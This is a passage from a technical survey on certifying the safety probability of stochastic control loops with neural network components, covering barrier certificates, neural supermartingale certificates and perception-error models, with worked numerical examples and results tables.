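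A barrier that is too steep also fails. Laurenti and Lahijanian use the extreme case, the function that is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, to show that closeness to the true final value $V_T$ is not enough. In the running example, this function's largest expected increase in one step is 0.159, just inside the boundary, so the bound over ten steps is a vacuous 1.59. Among single powers, the bound falls from 0.14 for $x^4/16$ to 0.083 for $x^6/64$, then rises to 0.15 for $x^8/256$. The saturated controller can subtract only 0.5 per step, which does not offset the noise when the barrier is steep. For functions that grow like $e^{\lambda x}$, the noise multiplies the expected score by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ and the correction multiplies it by $e^{-\lambda/2}$. These factors cancel at $\lambda = 4$, which makes it a good choice for the cosh barrier.

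The quadratic barrier corresponds to the mean-square argument for bounding deviations, and the cosh barrier corresponds to the exponential-moment argument. The cosh bound is still far below the ten-step deviation bound of 0.42, because the barrier condition uses the actual $f$ at each state.

### A barrier that also shrinks

Santoyo and colleagues use a stronger condition that takes some account of the controller's pull:

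$$\mathbb{E}[B(f(x)+w)] \le c\,B(x) + \beta, \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

If $c + \beta \le 1$, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{failure within } T) \le 1 - (1-\eta)(1-\beta)^T,$$

and otherwise it is $\eta c^T + \beta(1-c^T)/(1-c)$.

The first formula follows by induction. Suppose that with $m$ steps left the failure probability is at most $1-(1-B)(1-\beta)^m$. With $m+1$ steps left, the expected value of $1-B$ after the next step is at least $1-cB-\beta$, which is at least $(1-B)(1-\beta)$ because $c \le 1-\beta$. So the bound also holds with $m+1$ steps left.

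For the quadratic barrier, $|f(x)| \le 0.75|x|$ gives $c = 0.5625$ with the same $\beta$, and the bound falls from 0.625 to $1 - 0.9375^{10} = 0.476$. The improvement becomes negligible when both bounds are small, where a tighter bound would be most useful, because $1-(1-\beta)^T$ is then nearly $\beta T$.

### Finding a barrier when $f$ contains a network

For larger systems, a program has to search for $B$. The usual approach restricts $B$ to polynomials of a chosen degree and uses *sum-of-squares* optimisation. A sum of squares of polynomials cannot be negative, and a semidefinite program, which is a type of convex optimisation over matrices, can search for a way to write a polynomial in this form. If a polynomial $p$ only has to be non-negative where $h(x) \ge 0$, the program searches for a sum of squares $\lambda$ such that $p - \lambda h$ is also a sum of squares. All four barrier conditions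 fit this form if $f$ is a polynomial, and the program minimises $\eta + \beta T$.

A ReLU network is not a polynomial. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, get around this by cutting the safe set into cells and using bound propagation to find linear functions with $\underline f_q(x) \le f(x) \le \overline f_q(x)$ on each cell $q$. They then replace $f(x)$ with a free variable $y$ and require

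$$\mathbb{E}[B(y+w)] \le B(x) + \beta \quad\text{whenever } x \in q \text{ and } \underline f_q(x) \le y \le \overline f_q(x).$$

This is a polynomial condition in $x$ and $y$. It may be stricter than necessary, because $y$ can take values that the network never produces, but the bound is still valid. The barrier's degree must be at least 2, since a non-constant linear function is negative somewhere.

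The bounds on $y$ need to depend on $x$. In the running example, the linear bounds on the cell $[0.5, 1.5]$ are $0.5x \le f(x) \le 0.75x - 0.125$. With $B = x^2/4$, the expected change in this cell is at most 0.016, below $\beta = 0.0625$. If we keep only the range $0.25 \le y \le 1$, the condition must also hold for $x = 0.5$ with $y = 1$. That impossible pair has an expected change of 0.25, which quadruples $\beta$ and makes the bound vacuous from the fourth step. Mazouz and colleagues found the same effect on a small pendulum network with 120 cells, where the certified safety was 0.995 with linear bounds and 0.468 with intervals.

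The networks model the whole closed loop, including the controller and the physics, so the guarantees apply to the learned model. The table gives results for linear bounds and degree-4 barriers.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Cells | $\beta$ | Certified safety | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.4 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.458 | 0.492 | 6 |
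| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.385 | 0.599 | 225 |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.415 | 0.384 | 401 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 1.00 | 0 | 171 |
| Double pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.863 | 0.088 | 26 |

These probabilities appear to cover a single time step. The paper gives no horizon for them, but they match $1 - (\eta + \beta T)$ only for $T = 1$. Over ten steps, the barrier in the first row would certify a probability of about 0.95, and the others would certify nothing.

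Where the certificate was too weak, Mazouz and colleagues added a corrective input in the cells with the largest expected increase. This usually raised the certified safety to 0.95 or more and reduced $\beta$ to $10^{-6}$, so those certificates would barely weaken over longer horizons. For a two-layer pendulum network, only about a quarter of the 480 cells needed a correction. However, the certificate applies to the modified controller, so it doesn't verify the original one.

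### Piecewise-constant barriers

Since the method already needs a partition, $B$ can take one value per cell. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. If $B$ equals $b_i$ on cell $i$ and 1 on the unsafe set, its expected next value is a sum of the $b_j$ weighted by the transition probabilities. The intervals from the previous section bound those probabilities, and the condition must hold for every distribution the intervals allow.

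In the running example, a simple barrier $B$ takes three values, 0 for $|x| < 1$, $v$ for $1 \le |x| < 2$, and 1 for $|x| \ge 2$. From the inner region, the worst state is next to $|x| = 1$, where the expected change in $B$ is $0.0013 + 0.1587v$. From the outer region, the worst state is next to $|x| = 2$, where the expected change is $0.1587 + 0.6827v - v$. The two expected changes are equal at $v = 0.33$, which gives $\beta = 0.054$ and a ten-step bound of 0.54. This bound is already tighter than the one from the quadratic barrier.

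Choosing the values is a linear program whose size grows with the square of the number of cells. The 2024 paper presents two algorithms that need less computation. The first alternates between proposing a barrier and using the greedy rule from interval value iteration to find the transition probabilities that most violate the barrier's condition, and it still reaches the exact optimum. The second runs gradient descent on $\eta + \beta T$. Stopping it early gives a looser bound that is still valid, because any non-negative values form a barrier once the algorithm has computed the matching $\eta$ and $\beta$.

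The next table shows results for $T = 10$ from the gradient-descent version and the best sum-of-squares result for the same system. The gradient-descent times include computing the transition intervals.

| System | State variables | Cells | Certified safety | Time | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum network | 2 | 480 | 0.999 | 56 seconds | 0.999 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 2,400 | 0.998 | 34 minutes | 0 |
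| Quadrotor | 6 | 46,656 | 0.912 | 2.8 hours | 0.900 |
| Quadrotor, two obstacles | 6 | 46,656 | 0.900 | 2.9 hours | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 128,000 | 0.560 | 11.6 hours | 0 |

Piecewise-constant barriers have their clearest advantage over polynomial ones when there are obstacles inside the safe region. A polynomial has to rise to 1 at a small obstacle and fall again right beside it. In a two-dimensional test with two such obstacles, a polynomial barrier of degree 30 certified a safety probability of 0.075, while a piecewise-constant barrier certified 0.93.

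Only the pendulum contains a neural network. Its initial set is also much smaller than in the 2022 experiments, which helps explain the better result. The other systems use time steps of 0.01 seconds, so ten steps cover a tenth of a second of flight or driving. In eight dimensions, 128,000 cells is between four and five per axis, and the certified probability is 0.56, compared with about 0.95 in simulation.

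For a fixed controller and horizon, interval value iteration on the same cells uses the same intervals with less computation. Its bound is always at least as tight as the barrier's, because its values start no higher than the barrier's values $b_i$ and each backward step adds at most $\beta$ to the amount by which they can exceed $b_i$. In the running example with 40 cells, value iteration gives 0.016 and the best piecewise-constant barrier about 0.02. I would therefore use a piecewise-constant barrier mainly when its form is useful, for example as a compact proof that someone else can check in one pass, or in designing a controller. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) finds the barrier and the control inputs together in one linear program. With $K$ cells, the program has $3K^2 + 8K + 2$ variables, or about three million for a thousand cells.

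A compromise is to let $B$ be linear on each cell. *Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design* (2023) does this, and it too reduces the search for $B$ to a linear program.

### Current tools

*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen et al., 2026) combines the sum-of-squares and piecewise-constant methods in one open-source toolbox. It accepts linear and polynomial systems, and any other $f$ for which the user supplies linear bounds on each cell, such as those from bound propagation on a network. The noise must be Gaussian, additive, and independent between coordinates.

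The new toolbox was tested at $T = 10$ on systems with one to six state variables, against two earlier tools that support only sum-of-squares barriers. According to the results section, it was 5 to 1,000 times faster than the closer competitor, PRoTECT, although the abstract gives "four orders of magnitude". It could also handle polynomials up to degree 30, while the older MATLAB tool could not go beyond degree 12. Neither competitor accepts a neural network, and the only neural benchmark is again the two-dimensional pendulum. The default horizon is a single step, so users should set their own.

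Semidefinite solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and satisfy their constraints only up to a tolerance, so a sum-of-squares result gives a sound bound only after a separate check confirms that the returned polynomial meets the barrier conditions.

### How conservative are barriers?

The main objection to barrier certificates is that they give loose bounds. Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrate this with a one-dimensional random walk, $x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t)$, where $w(t)$ has standard deviation 0.1. The system starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The true probability of success is 0.9884. Polynomial barriers certify a success probability of at least 0.001 at degree 2, 0.8275 at degree 4 and 0.8386 at degree 12, with no further improvement at degree 16. An interval Markov chain certifies 0.975 with cells of width 0.02, but only 0.751 with cells of width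 0.1, which is less than the degree-4 polynomial certifies.

The plateau is mostly the fault of the conditions. Let $\tau$ be the average time until the system leaves the safe set. The score starts at $\eta$ or less, gains at most $\beta$ per step on average, and must be at least 1 on exit, so $\eta + \beta\tau \ge 1$. It follows that

$$\eta + \beta T \ge \frac{T}{\tau} \quad\text{for } T \le \tau,$$

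whatever the shape of $B$. The random walk takes about 106 steps on average to leave from 0.25, so no barrier of this form can certify more than about 0.91. More cells or a higher degree cannot close the rest of the gap. Mazouz and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that piecewise-constant barriers become at least as good as any continuous barrier as the cells shrink, but that is convergence to the best barrier bound, which can still be well above the true failure probability.

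How much this matters depends on the system. In the running example, the average exit time $\tau(x)$ from a state $x$ is about 750 steps at the target. The limit at $T = 10$ is then 0.013, only about a quarter above the true value of 0.0107, and the barrier $1 - \tau(x)/\tau(0)$ attains this limit. So most of the slack in the cosh barrier's bound of 0.053 comes from the barrier's shape, and a better search could remove it. At $T = 2$ the limit is 0.0027, while the true value is 0.0006, because the bound includes the long-run risk from the first step, when the state has not yet had time to spread.

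Other approaches change the barrier conditions. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows conditions that span several time steps and uses neural networks as barriers. One could also let $B$ vary with time. The best choice is then the exact failure probability $V_k$, which removes the conservatism. However, a single function is no longer enough, and the search becomes the backward recursion that barriers were meant to avoid.

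## Neural certificates and the check of expected decrease

A *neural certificate* is a trained network used in place of a polynomial or piecewise barrier. Training may fail, but a separate program checks the trained network over all states and rejects it if it violates any condition, so a successful result is no weaker. The hardest part of the check is proving that the network's expected output falls from one step to the next.

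### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Lechner, Žikelić and co-authors developed this approach in 2022 and 2023, first for stability and then for *reach-avoid* properties, which require the system to reach a target set without entering the unsafe set on the way. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use the same conditions. A continuous function $V \ge 0$ is a *reach-avoid supermartingale* if, for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

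$$\begin{aligned}
V(x) &\le 1 && \text{for every initial } x,\\
V(x) &\ge \tfrac{1}{1-\rho} && \text{for every unsafe } x,\\
\mathbb{E}[V(f(x)+w)] &\le V(x) - \varepsilon && \text{for every } x \text{ outside the target with } V(x) < \tfrac{1}{1-\rho}.
\end{aligned}$$

From every initial state, the system then reaches the target safely with probability at least $\rho$.

To prove this, we stop each path at the first time $\sigma$ when it is in the target or $V$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$. Until then, $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and is never negative, the mean of $\sigma$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so a path stops eventually with probability 1. The mean of $V$ at the stopping time is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that $V$ is then at least $1/(1-\rho)$ is at most $1-\rho$. All other paths stop in the target without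 having met an unsafe state, because $V$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at every unsafe state.

This bound does not grow with the horizon, unlike the barrier bound $\eta + \beta T$, but it only covers the time until the system reaches the target. The system may still fail afterwards, and under Gaussian noise it will eventually do so.

### The running example with $V = |x|$

Suppose the example's loop may start anywhere in $|x| \le 1$ and has to reach $|x| \le 0.6$ before it reaches $|x| \ge 2$. The function $V(x) = |x|$ is at most 1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe set, so it can certify $\rho = 0.5$ if it also decreases in expectation. With $m = f(x)$ and noise of standard deviation 0.5,

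$$\mathbb{E}\,|m+w| = 0.399\,e^{-2m^2} + m\,\big(2\Phi(2m)-1\big).$$

| $x$ | $f(x)$ | Expected next $\lvert x\rvert$ | Expected decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.430 | −0.030 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.469 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.008 | 0.492 |

Close to zero, the noise moves the state outwards faster than the controller brings it back, so the condition could not hold without a target. Outside the target, the expected decrease is smallest at the edge, where it is 0.131, so the certificate is valid.

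The true probability of reaching the target safely is about 0.994 even from $|x| = 1$. The certified probability of 0.5 is much lower because $|x|$ only doubles between the edge of the initial set and the unsafe set.

### From a grid to every state

For a network there is usually no formula to inspect, so the verifier evaluates the expected decrease on a grid and adds a safety margin for the states in between. Let $\tau$ be the *mesh size*, the greatest distance from a grid point to any state in its cell. (In several dimensions, this means the sum of the distances along the axes.) Badings and colleagues require, at every grid point $\tilde x$ whose cell is relevant,

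$$\mathbb{E}[V(f(\tilde x)+w)] < V_{\min} - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\, L_g\,(1+L_\pi).$$

$V_{\min}$ is a lower bound on $V$ over the cell, computed by bound propagation, and $L_V$, $L_g$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the physics and the controller. If the state moves by $\tau$, the controller's output moves by at most $L_\pi\tau$, the next state by at most $L_g(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and $V$ at the next state by at most $K\tau$. The inequality at the grid point therefore implies the decrease throughout the cell.

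In the example, $L_V = L_g = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, so $K = 1.5$. Since $V_{\min}$ can also be $\tau$ below the value at the grid point, the decrease there must exceed $2.5\tau$. A mesh size below $0.131/2.5 = 0.052$ is enough for every grid point outside the target. With $\tau = 0.05$, we can cover the region from 0.6 to 2 with 14 cells of width 0.1. The first cell is centred at 0.65, where the decrease is 0.170 and the required decrease is 0.125.

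The constant 2.5 is pessimistic because the formula for $K$ allows the state and the control to push in the same direction, although this controller always opposes the state. Using the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map itself, which is 1, would reduce the margin to $2\tau$.

### Cells of noise, and the Gaussian tail

The expected output of a network also needs a bound. The verifier divides the noise values into cells $C$ and uses

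$$\mathbb{E}[V(f(\tilde x)+w)] \le \sum_C P(w \in C)\,\max_{w \in C} V(f(\tilde x)+w),$$

where bound propagation supplies an upper bound on each maximum. In the example, noise cells of width 0.05 raise the estimate by about 0.025. At the grid point 0.65, the decrease exceeds the margin by 0.045, so the proof still goes through.

Gaussian noise makes the outermost cells infinitely wide, and a function such as $|x|$ has no maximum there. Badings and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the noise and the state both lie in closed, bounded sets. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) makes the same assumption, so neither set of guarantees applies directly to the Gaussian system.

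A simple fix is to cap $V$ at $1/(1-\rho)$, which preserves all three conditions. Each outer cell then adds at most its probability times that cap. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a cut at four standard deviations, the tail adds 0.0001 to the expectation. With $\rho = 0.999999$, the same cut would add 63 and hide any decrease, but a cut at six standard deviations would add only 0.002.

We can also certify the system with truncated noise and then bound the effect of the omitted tail. A path takes at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average before it stops. If each disturbance lies outside the truncated range with probability $p$, the tail therefore adds at most $p/\varepsilon$ to the probability of failing before reaching the target. For the example with a cut at four standard deviations, this bound is $0.000063/0.131$, or about 0.0005.

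### Learner and verifier

To find $V$, Badings and colleagues alternate between a *learner*, which trains a candidate network, and a *verifier*, which either proves the conditions or returns states where they fail.

The learner minimises a loss with one term for each condition. The term for expected decrease averages over sampled noise, which is accurate enough for training but not sufficient for a proof. Some of the training states are random, and the rest are counterexamples from earlier rounds.

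When the verifier cannot prove a condition in some cell, it checks the condition at the grid point itself. If the condition fails there, the candidate is wrong and goes back to the learner. Otherwise the margin may be too large, so the verifier splits the cell into smaller ones, sized by the amount by which the check failed, and checks again. It leaves the cells that passed alone. A typical run takes three to ten rounds, with about 20 seconds of verification in each.

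The learner adjusts both the controller and the certificate, so a successful run certifies the final controller, which may differ from the one the user supplied. This makes the method less suited to checking a controller that must stay fixed.

### High probabilities and logarithmic certificates

$V$ must rise from 1 on the initial set to $1/(1-\rho)$ on the unsafe set, which is one million for $\rho = 0.999999$. Such a steep function has a large Lipschitz constant, so the check requires a fine mesh.

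The effect is already strong at moderate probabilities. In the running example, adding 12 times the cosh barrier from the previous section to $|x|$ gives

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{1.22}\left(|x| + 12\,\frac{\cosh(4x)}{\cosh(8)}\right).$$

This function raises $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.91. But its slope reaches 40 near the boundary, and its smallest expected decrease is only 0.056, so the mesh size has to fall from 0.05 to about 0.00056, which takes 2,500 cells instead of 28. Most of these cells are unnecessary, because the margin uses the steepest slope anywhere, while the decrease is smallest near the target, where the function is almost as flat as before.

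Badings and colleagues avoid this by training a network $U$ to represent $\log V$. The conditions become $U \le 0$ at the start, $U \ge \log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ in the unsafe set, and

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{U(f(x)+w)}\big] \le U(x) - \varepsilon$$

outside the target. For $\rho = 0.999999$, $U$ only has to rise to 13.8.

On the grid, the logarithmic check subtracts the margin $\tau K$ from $U$, where $K$ uses the Lipschitz constant of $U$. This multiplies $V$ by $e^{-\tau K}$ instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so the margin is small wherever $V$ is small. Badings and colleagues give an example with $\rho = 0.9999$, and its figures fit $K = 20$ and $\tau = 0.001$. At a state with $U = 5$, where $V$ is 148, the logarithmic check requires an expected next value below 145.5. The ordinary check would require a value below −51.6, which is impossible for a non-negative function. To allow the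 same expected next value as the logarithmic check, it would need a mesh more than 60 times finer along each axis, which in two dimensions means at least 3,600 times as many cells.

Their other improvement is a tighter Lipschitz constant for the networks. The usual bound multiplies the constants of the layers, which for the example's controller gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, twice the true value. Badings and colleagues write each ReLU as half the identity plus half an absolute value, so for the identity part they can multiply the weight matrices before taking the norm. In the example, the two neurons cancel and this norm is 0. Averaging it with the usual bound of 1 gives the exact value, 0.5. They also give less weight to neurons that have little influence on the output.

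The next table shows the highest probability each version certified and the average time. The highest probability tested was 0.999999. A version counts as successful if at least eight of ten training runs finished within 30 minutes. Controllers and certificates had three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

| System | State variables | Neither improvement | Both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
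| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 0.9 or above | 0.999999 (454 s) |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 0.9999 (400 s) |

The version with neither improvement reimplements the 2023 method, and its results broadly match the original ones. The logarithm accounts for most of the gain on the pendulum, where the version without the tighter constants reached 0.999999. The harder linear system and the planar robot needed both improvements.

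These results are far stronger than any obtained with barriers on neural systems of similar size, but the systems still have few state variables. On a system with four state variables, only five of ten runs succeeded at $\rho = 0.9999$, and they took up to 90 minutes. The initial controllers had also been trained with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. When Badings and colleagues started instead from controllers trained with four standard algorithms, neither of the two learner settings they tried worked on every benchmark.

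### Checking without a grid

*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grid with a solver for logical formulas. Its certificate is a barrier with $\beta = 0$, so the barrier's value at a state bounds the probability of ever failing from there. In the running example, that probability is 1. The solver, Z3, searches all of $\mathbb{R}^n$ for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions, so neither the state nor the noise has to be bounded.

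However, Z3 needs a formula for the expected next value. Under Gaussian noise, the expected output of a ReLU network contains the normal distribution function, which the paper's polynomial encoding cannot express. The programs printed in the paper use only coin flips as their source of randomness, so they do not show that the method works with Gaussian noise in practice.

The 17 benchmarks are small programs, such as a robot moving beside a cliff, with no neural controller. The certificates have at most four neurons in a layer. At least eight of ten runs succeeded on each benchmark, except for one on which a variant of the training method never succeeded. Training took 3 to 169 seconds and checking took 1 to 85. Linear certificates took less than half a second, but none existed for four of the programs. The neural bounds were clearly lower than the linear ones on six of the other programs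 and slightly higher on the remaining seven.

Even the improved bounds can be extremely loose. In one benchmark, a robot starts at position 10 and moves down by 2 or up by 1 with equal probability until it drops below 0. It fails if it passes 100. The neural certificate bounds the failure probability by 0.027, compared with 0.099 for the linear one. But the function $1.618^{\,x-100}$, whose base is the golden ratio, also satisfies the conditions and gives a bound below $10^{-18}$. Three ReLU neurons cannot approximate this exponential closely. The logarithm of the function is linear, so a logarithmic certificate could represent it with a single neuron.

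### Continuous time

A bound for discrete steps does not cover what happens between them. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, work directly with stochastic differential equations,

$$dX = f(X)\,dt + g(X)\,dW,$$

where $f$ is now the average rate of change and $W$ is a Wiener process, the continuous-time counterpart of accumulated Gaussian noise. For a certificate that does not depend on time, the expected rate of change in one dimension is

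$$f(x)V'(x) + \tfrac12 g(x)^2 V''(x),$$

which has to be negative outside the target. If $V$ is at most $\alpha$ at the start and at least $\beta$ in the unsafe set, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least $1-\alpha/\beta$.

The system $dX = -0.5X\,dt + 0.5\,dW$ is similar to the running example but evolves in continuous time. With $V = x^2$, the expected rate of change of $V$ is $-x^2 + 0.25$, which is at most −0.11 outside the target $|x| \le 0.6$. Starting from $|x| \le 1$, the system therefore reaches the target before $|x| = 2$ with probability at least $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.

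The certificate has to be twice differentiable, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks. In return, the method does not need to truncate the Gaussian increments, and the verifier evaluates derivatives at the current state instead of averaging over possible next states. Neustroev and colleagues also certify that the system stays in the target forever with a given probability. For this they assume that the noise vanishes at an equilibrium inside the target, which does not hold for constant gusts or for the example above.

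### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces a function that resembles a certificate already. The *value function* of a controller gives the expected total of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma < 1$. If the controller earns a reward of 1 per step once it has reached a target for good, the value rises as the target comes nearer. The function

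$$W(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \text{value}(x)$$

then falls in expectation, as Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove under suitable conditions. One of their examples is the loop $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t)$ with noise between −0.1 and 0.1, which needs at most seven steps to get from 100 to its target. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $W$ falls from 6.79 with seven steps to go to 5.85 with six to go.

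The theorem covers continuous states and a wide class of temporal properties, but only properties that hold with probability 1, so it does not apply to safety in the running example.

The experiments use a 20 × 20 grid world in which a move goes sideways a third of the time. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues computed the exact value functions of one controller that satisfies it and one that does not. The resulting certificates passed the check for all eight satisfying controllers and failed it for the others. A network trained to approximate these value functions would still need a proof of expected decrease at every state, and nobody has yet tested whether its errors would be small enough for that proof to succeed.

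### When training fails

A run that times out is inconclusive. Its counterexamples show that particular candidates were not valid certificates, but they are not unsafe paths of the real system. Even if the controller is safe, the run may time out because the requested $\rho$ is too high, the certificate network is too small or the mesh is too coarse.

Zhi and colleagues' tool tries successively weaker goals. It first searches for a neural barrier that rules out failure. If training fails, it searches for bounds on the probability of safety over unlimited time, and if the lower bound is too small to be useful, it searches for bounds over a finite horizon instead. It reports a timeout if the quantitative search fails too.

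The conditions that span several time steps reduced the verification effort by 25% on average across four control problems. Zhi and colleagues also simulate each system during training and penalise the gap between the simulated safety probability and the certificate's bound, which tightened the bounds by up to 47.5%.

The noise in their model affects the observation. It may be unbounded if its coordinates are independent, which allows many Gaussian sensor errors. But they also assume that the state stays in a bounded region, which rules out additive Gaussian process noise.

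### Reusing a certificate after a change

A certificate is specific to one closed-loop map, and even a local change, such as a wet patch on a warehouse floor, can invalidate it. Lutz and colleagues show how to recover a weaker guarantee without retraining. Let $S$ be the set of states where the dynamics may have changed. If $V$ is at least 1 throughout $S$, the old certificate still proves a probability of

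$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{\inf_{x \in S} V(x)}\right),$$

whatever the new dynamics in $S$ are.

This is because the decrease condition only applies where $V$ is below $1/(1-\rho')$, which excludes all of $S$. At every state outside $S$, the next step has the same distribution as before. In effect, the new guarantee counts any path that enters $S$ as failed. If the running example's dynamics change somewhere in $1.5 \le |x| < 2$, the certificate $|x|$ still gives $1 - 1/1.5 = 0.33$. If the change reaches into $|x| < 1$, the certificate gives no guarantee. Lutz and colleagues also prove that the same certificate cannot guarantee a higher threshold for every possible change.

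For a neural certificate, the only new computation is a lower bound on $V$ over $S$, which bound propagation provides. Lutz and colleagues tested this on a robot in a nine-room warehouse, with separate controllers steering it from room to room. Training a new certificate took 15 minutes on average, and reusing the old one reduced the computation by three orders of magnitude.

The guarantee for a route is the product of the guarantees for its legs, so the robot can also switch to a route that avoids the changed room. When one room became unknown, the certified probability of the best route averaged 0.38 with the old certificates, 0.20 with new ones trained from scratch, and 0.42 with ones retrained from the old certificates. The advantage of retraining from the old certificates came from cases where the changed room was next to the destination. In those cases, two certificates had low values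 in rooms the robot did not need to enter.

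## Perception error as a source of randomness in the loop

The methods described so far require a model of the controller's input. This input is usually the state itself. When it is a noisy observation, as in the certificates of Zhi and colleagues, the model includes the noise. Camera input is harder to model because the controller acts on an estimate that a *perception network* computes from an image, and no equation describes the image of a taxiway at dusk in the rain.

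The usual approach avoids modeling the image by treating the camera and network as one random component that takes the true state $s$ and returns an estimate $\hat s$ with probability $\alpha(\hat s \mid s)$. One can estimate these probabilities for a network of any size by running it on images whose true states are known and counting how often each $\hat s$ occurs for each $s$.

The alternative is to generate the images, as Katz, Corso and colleagues did in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). A learned image generator is a network, so the generator, perception network and controller can form one large network for a verification tool to analyse. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), Waite, Geng and colleagues object that such tools scale poorly to individual pixels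 in a closed loop, and that nobody knows how faithful the generated images are.

### Taxiing by confusion matrix

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The paper divides distance into five ranges and heading into three, then counts the network's estimates on 11,108 images in a *confusion matrix*, shown here for heading.

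| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

With physics $g$ and controller $\pi$, the closed loop becomes an ordinary Markov chain,

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_{\hat s} \alpha(\hat s \mid s)\,\big[\,g(s,\pi(\hat s)) = s'\,\big],$$

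where the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

For an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the published model gives a probability of 0.27 that a wrong estimate causes a right turn, which leaves the aircraft right of centre and heading right. A second right turn would break the 35-degree heading limit. That turn happens almost only if the network now estimates that the aircraft is on the centre line and heading left, which has a probability of 0.037. The probability of both turns is therefore 0.0098. The mirror-image path adds almost nothing, so the aircraft breaks the heading limit within two steps about 1% of the time.

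The model checker PRISM does this for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability, but it couldn't handle more than four steps in two hours. They left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The zero in the table comes from 2,101 images, so the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. They leave validation by hardware simulation to future work.

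### Ten steps with an unreliable camera

The running example shows how uncertainty about the error rate makes the failure probability uncertain. With the gusts switched off, the camera is the only source of randomness. A good frame gives the controller the exact state, while a bad frame gives it an estimate below −1 regardless of the true state. After a bad frame, the controller therefore applies its full correction of +0.5 and pushes the state to the right.

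Starting from 0, the safe states fall into four bins: $[0, 0.5)$, $[0.5, 1)$, $[1, 1.5)$ and $[1.5, 2)$. A bad frame moves the state up one bin or, from the last bin, into the unsafe set. A good frame moves it down one bin, or keeps it in the first bin if it is already there. The binned model is therefore exact, which is unusual.

Suppose the frame at each step is bad with probability $q$, independently of the other steps. For small $q$, the ten-step failure probability is about $7q^4$, because four bad frames in a row are enough to cause failure and the run can start at any of seven steps. The next table uses the full formula and the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which is a confidence interval for a proportion and contains the true value at least as often as stated.

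| Bad frames in the data | 95% interval for $q$ | Failure probability over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.00004 to 0.0070 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 0.0003 to 0.0015 |

The point estimate, $q = 0.1$, gives a failure probability of 0.0007. With 100 images, $q$ is uncertain by a factor of 3.6 and the failure probability by a factor of 170. Interval value iteration gives the same upper bounds because a higher rate of bad frames is worse at every step.

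### Error rates that change within a bin

In this example the error rate is the same everywhere, but real detectors usually work better close up. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that brakes when its network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. With $|S|$ bins, each interval has confidence $1-\alpha/|S|$, so by the union bound they all hold simultaneously with confidence $1-\alpha$.

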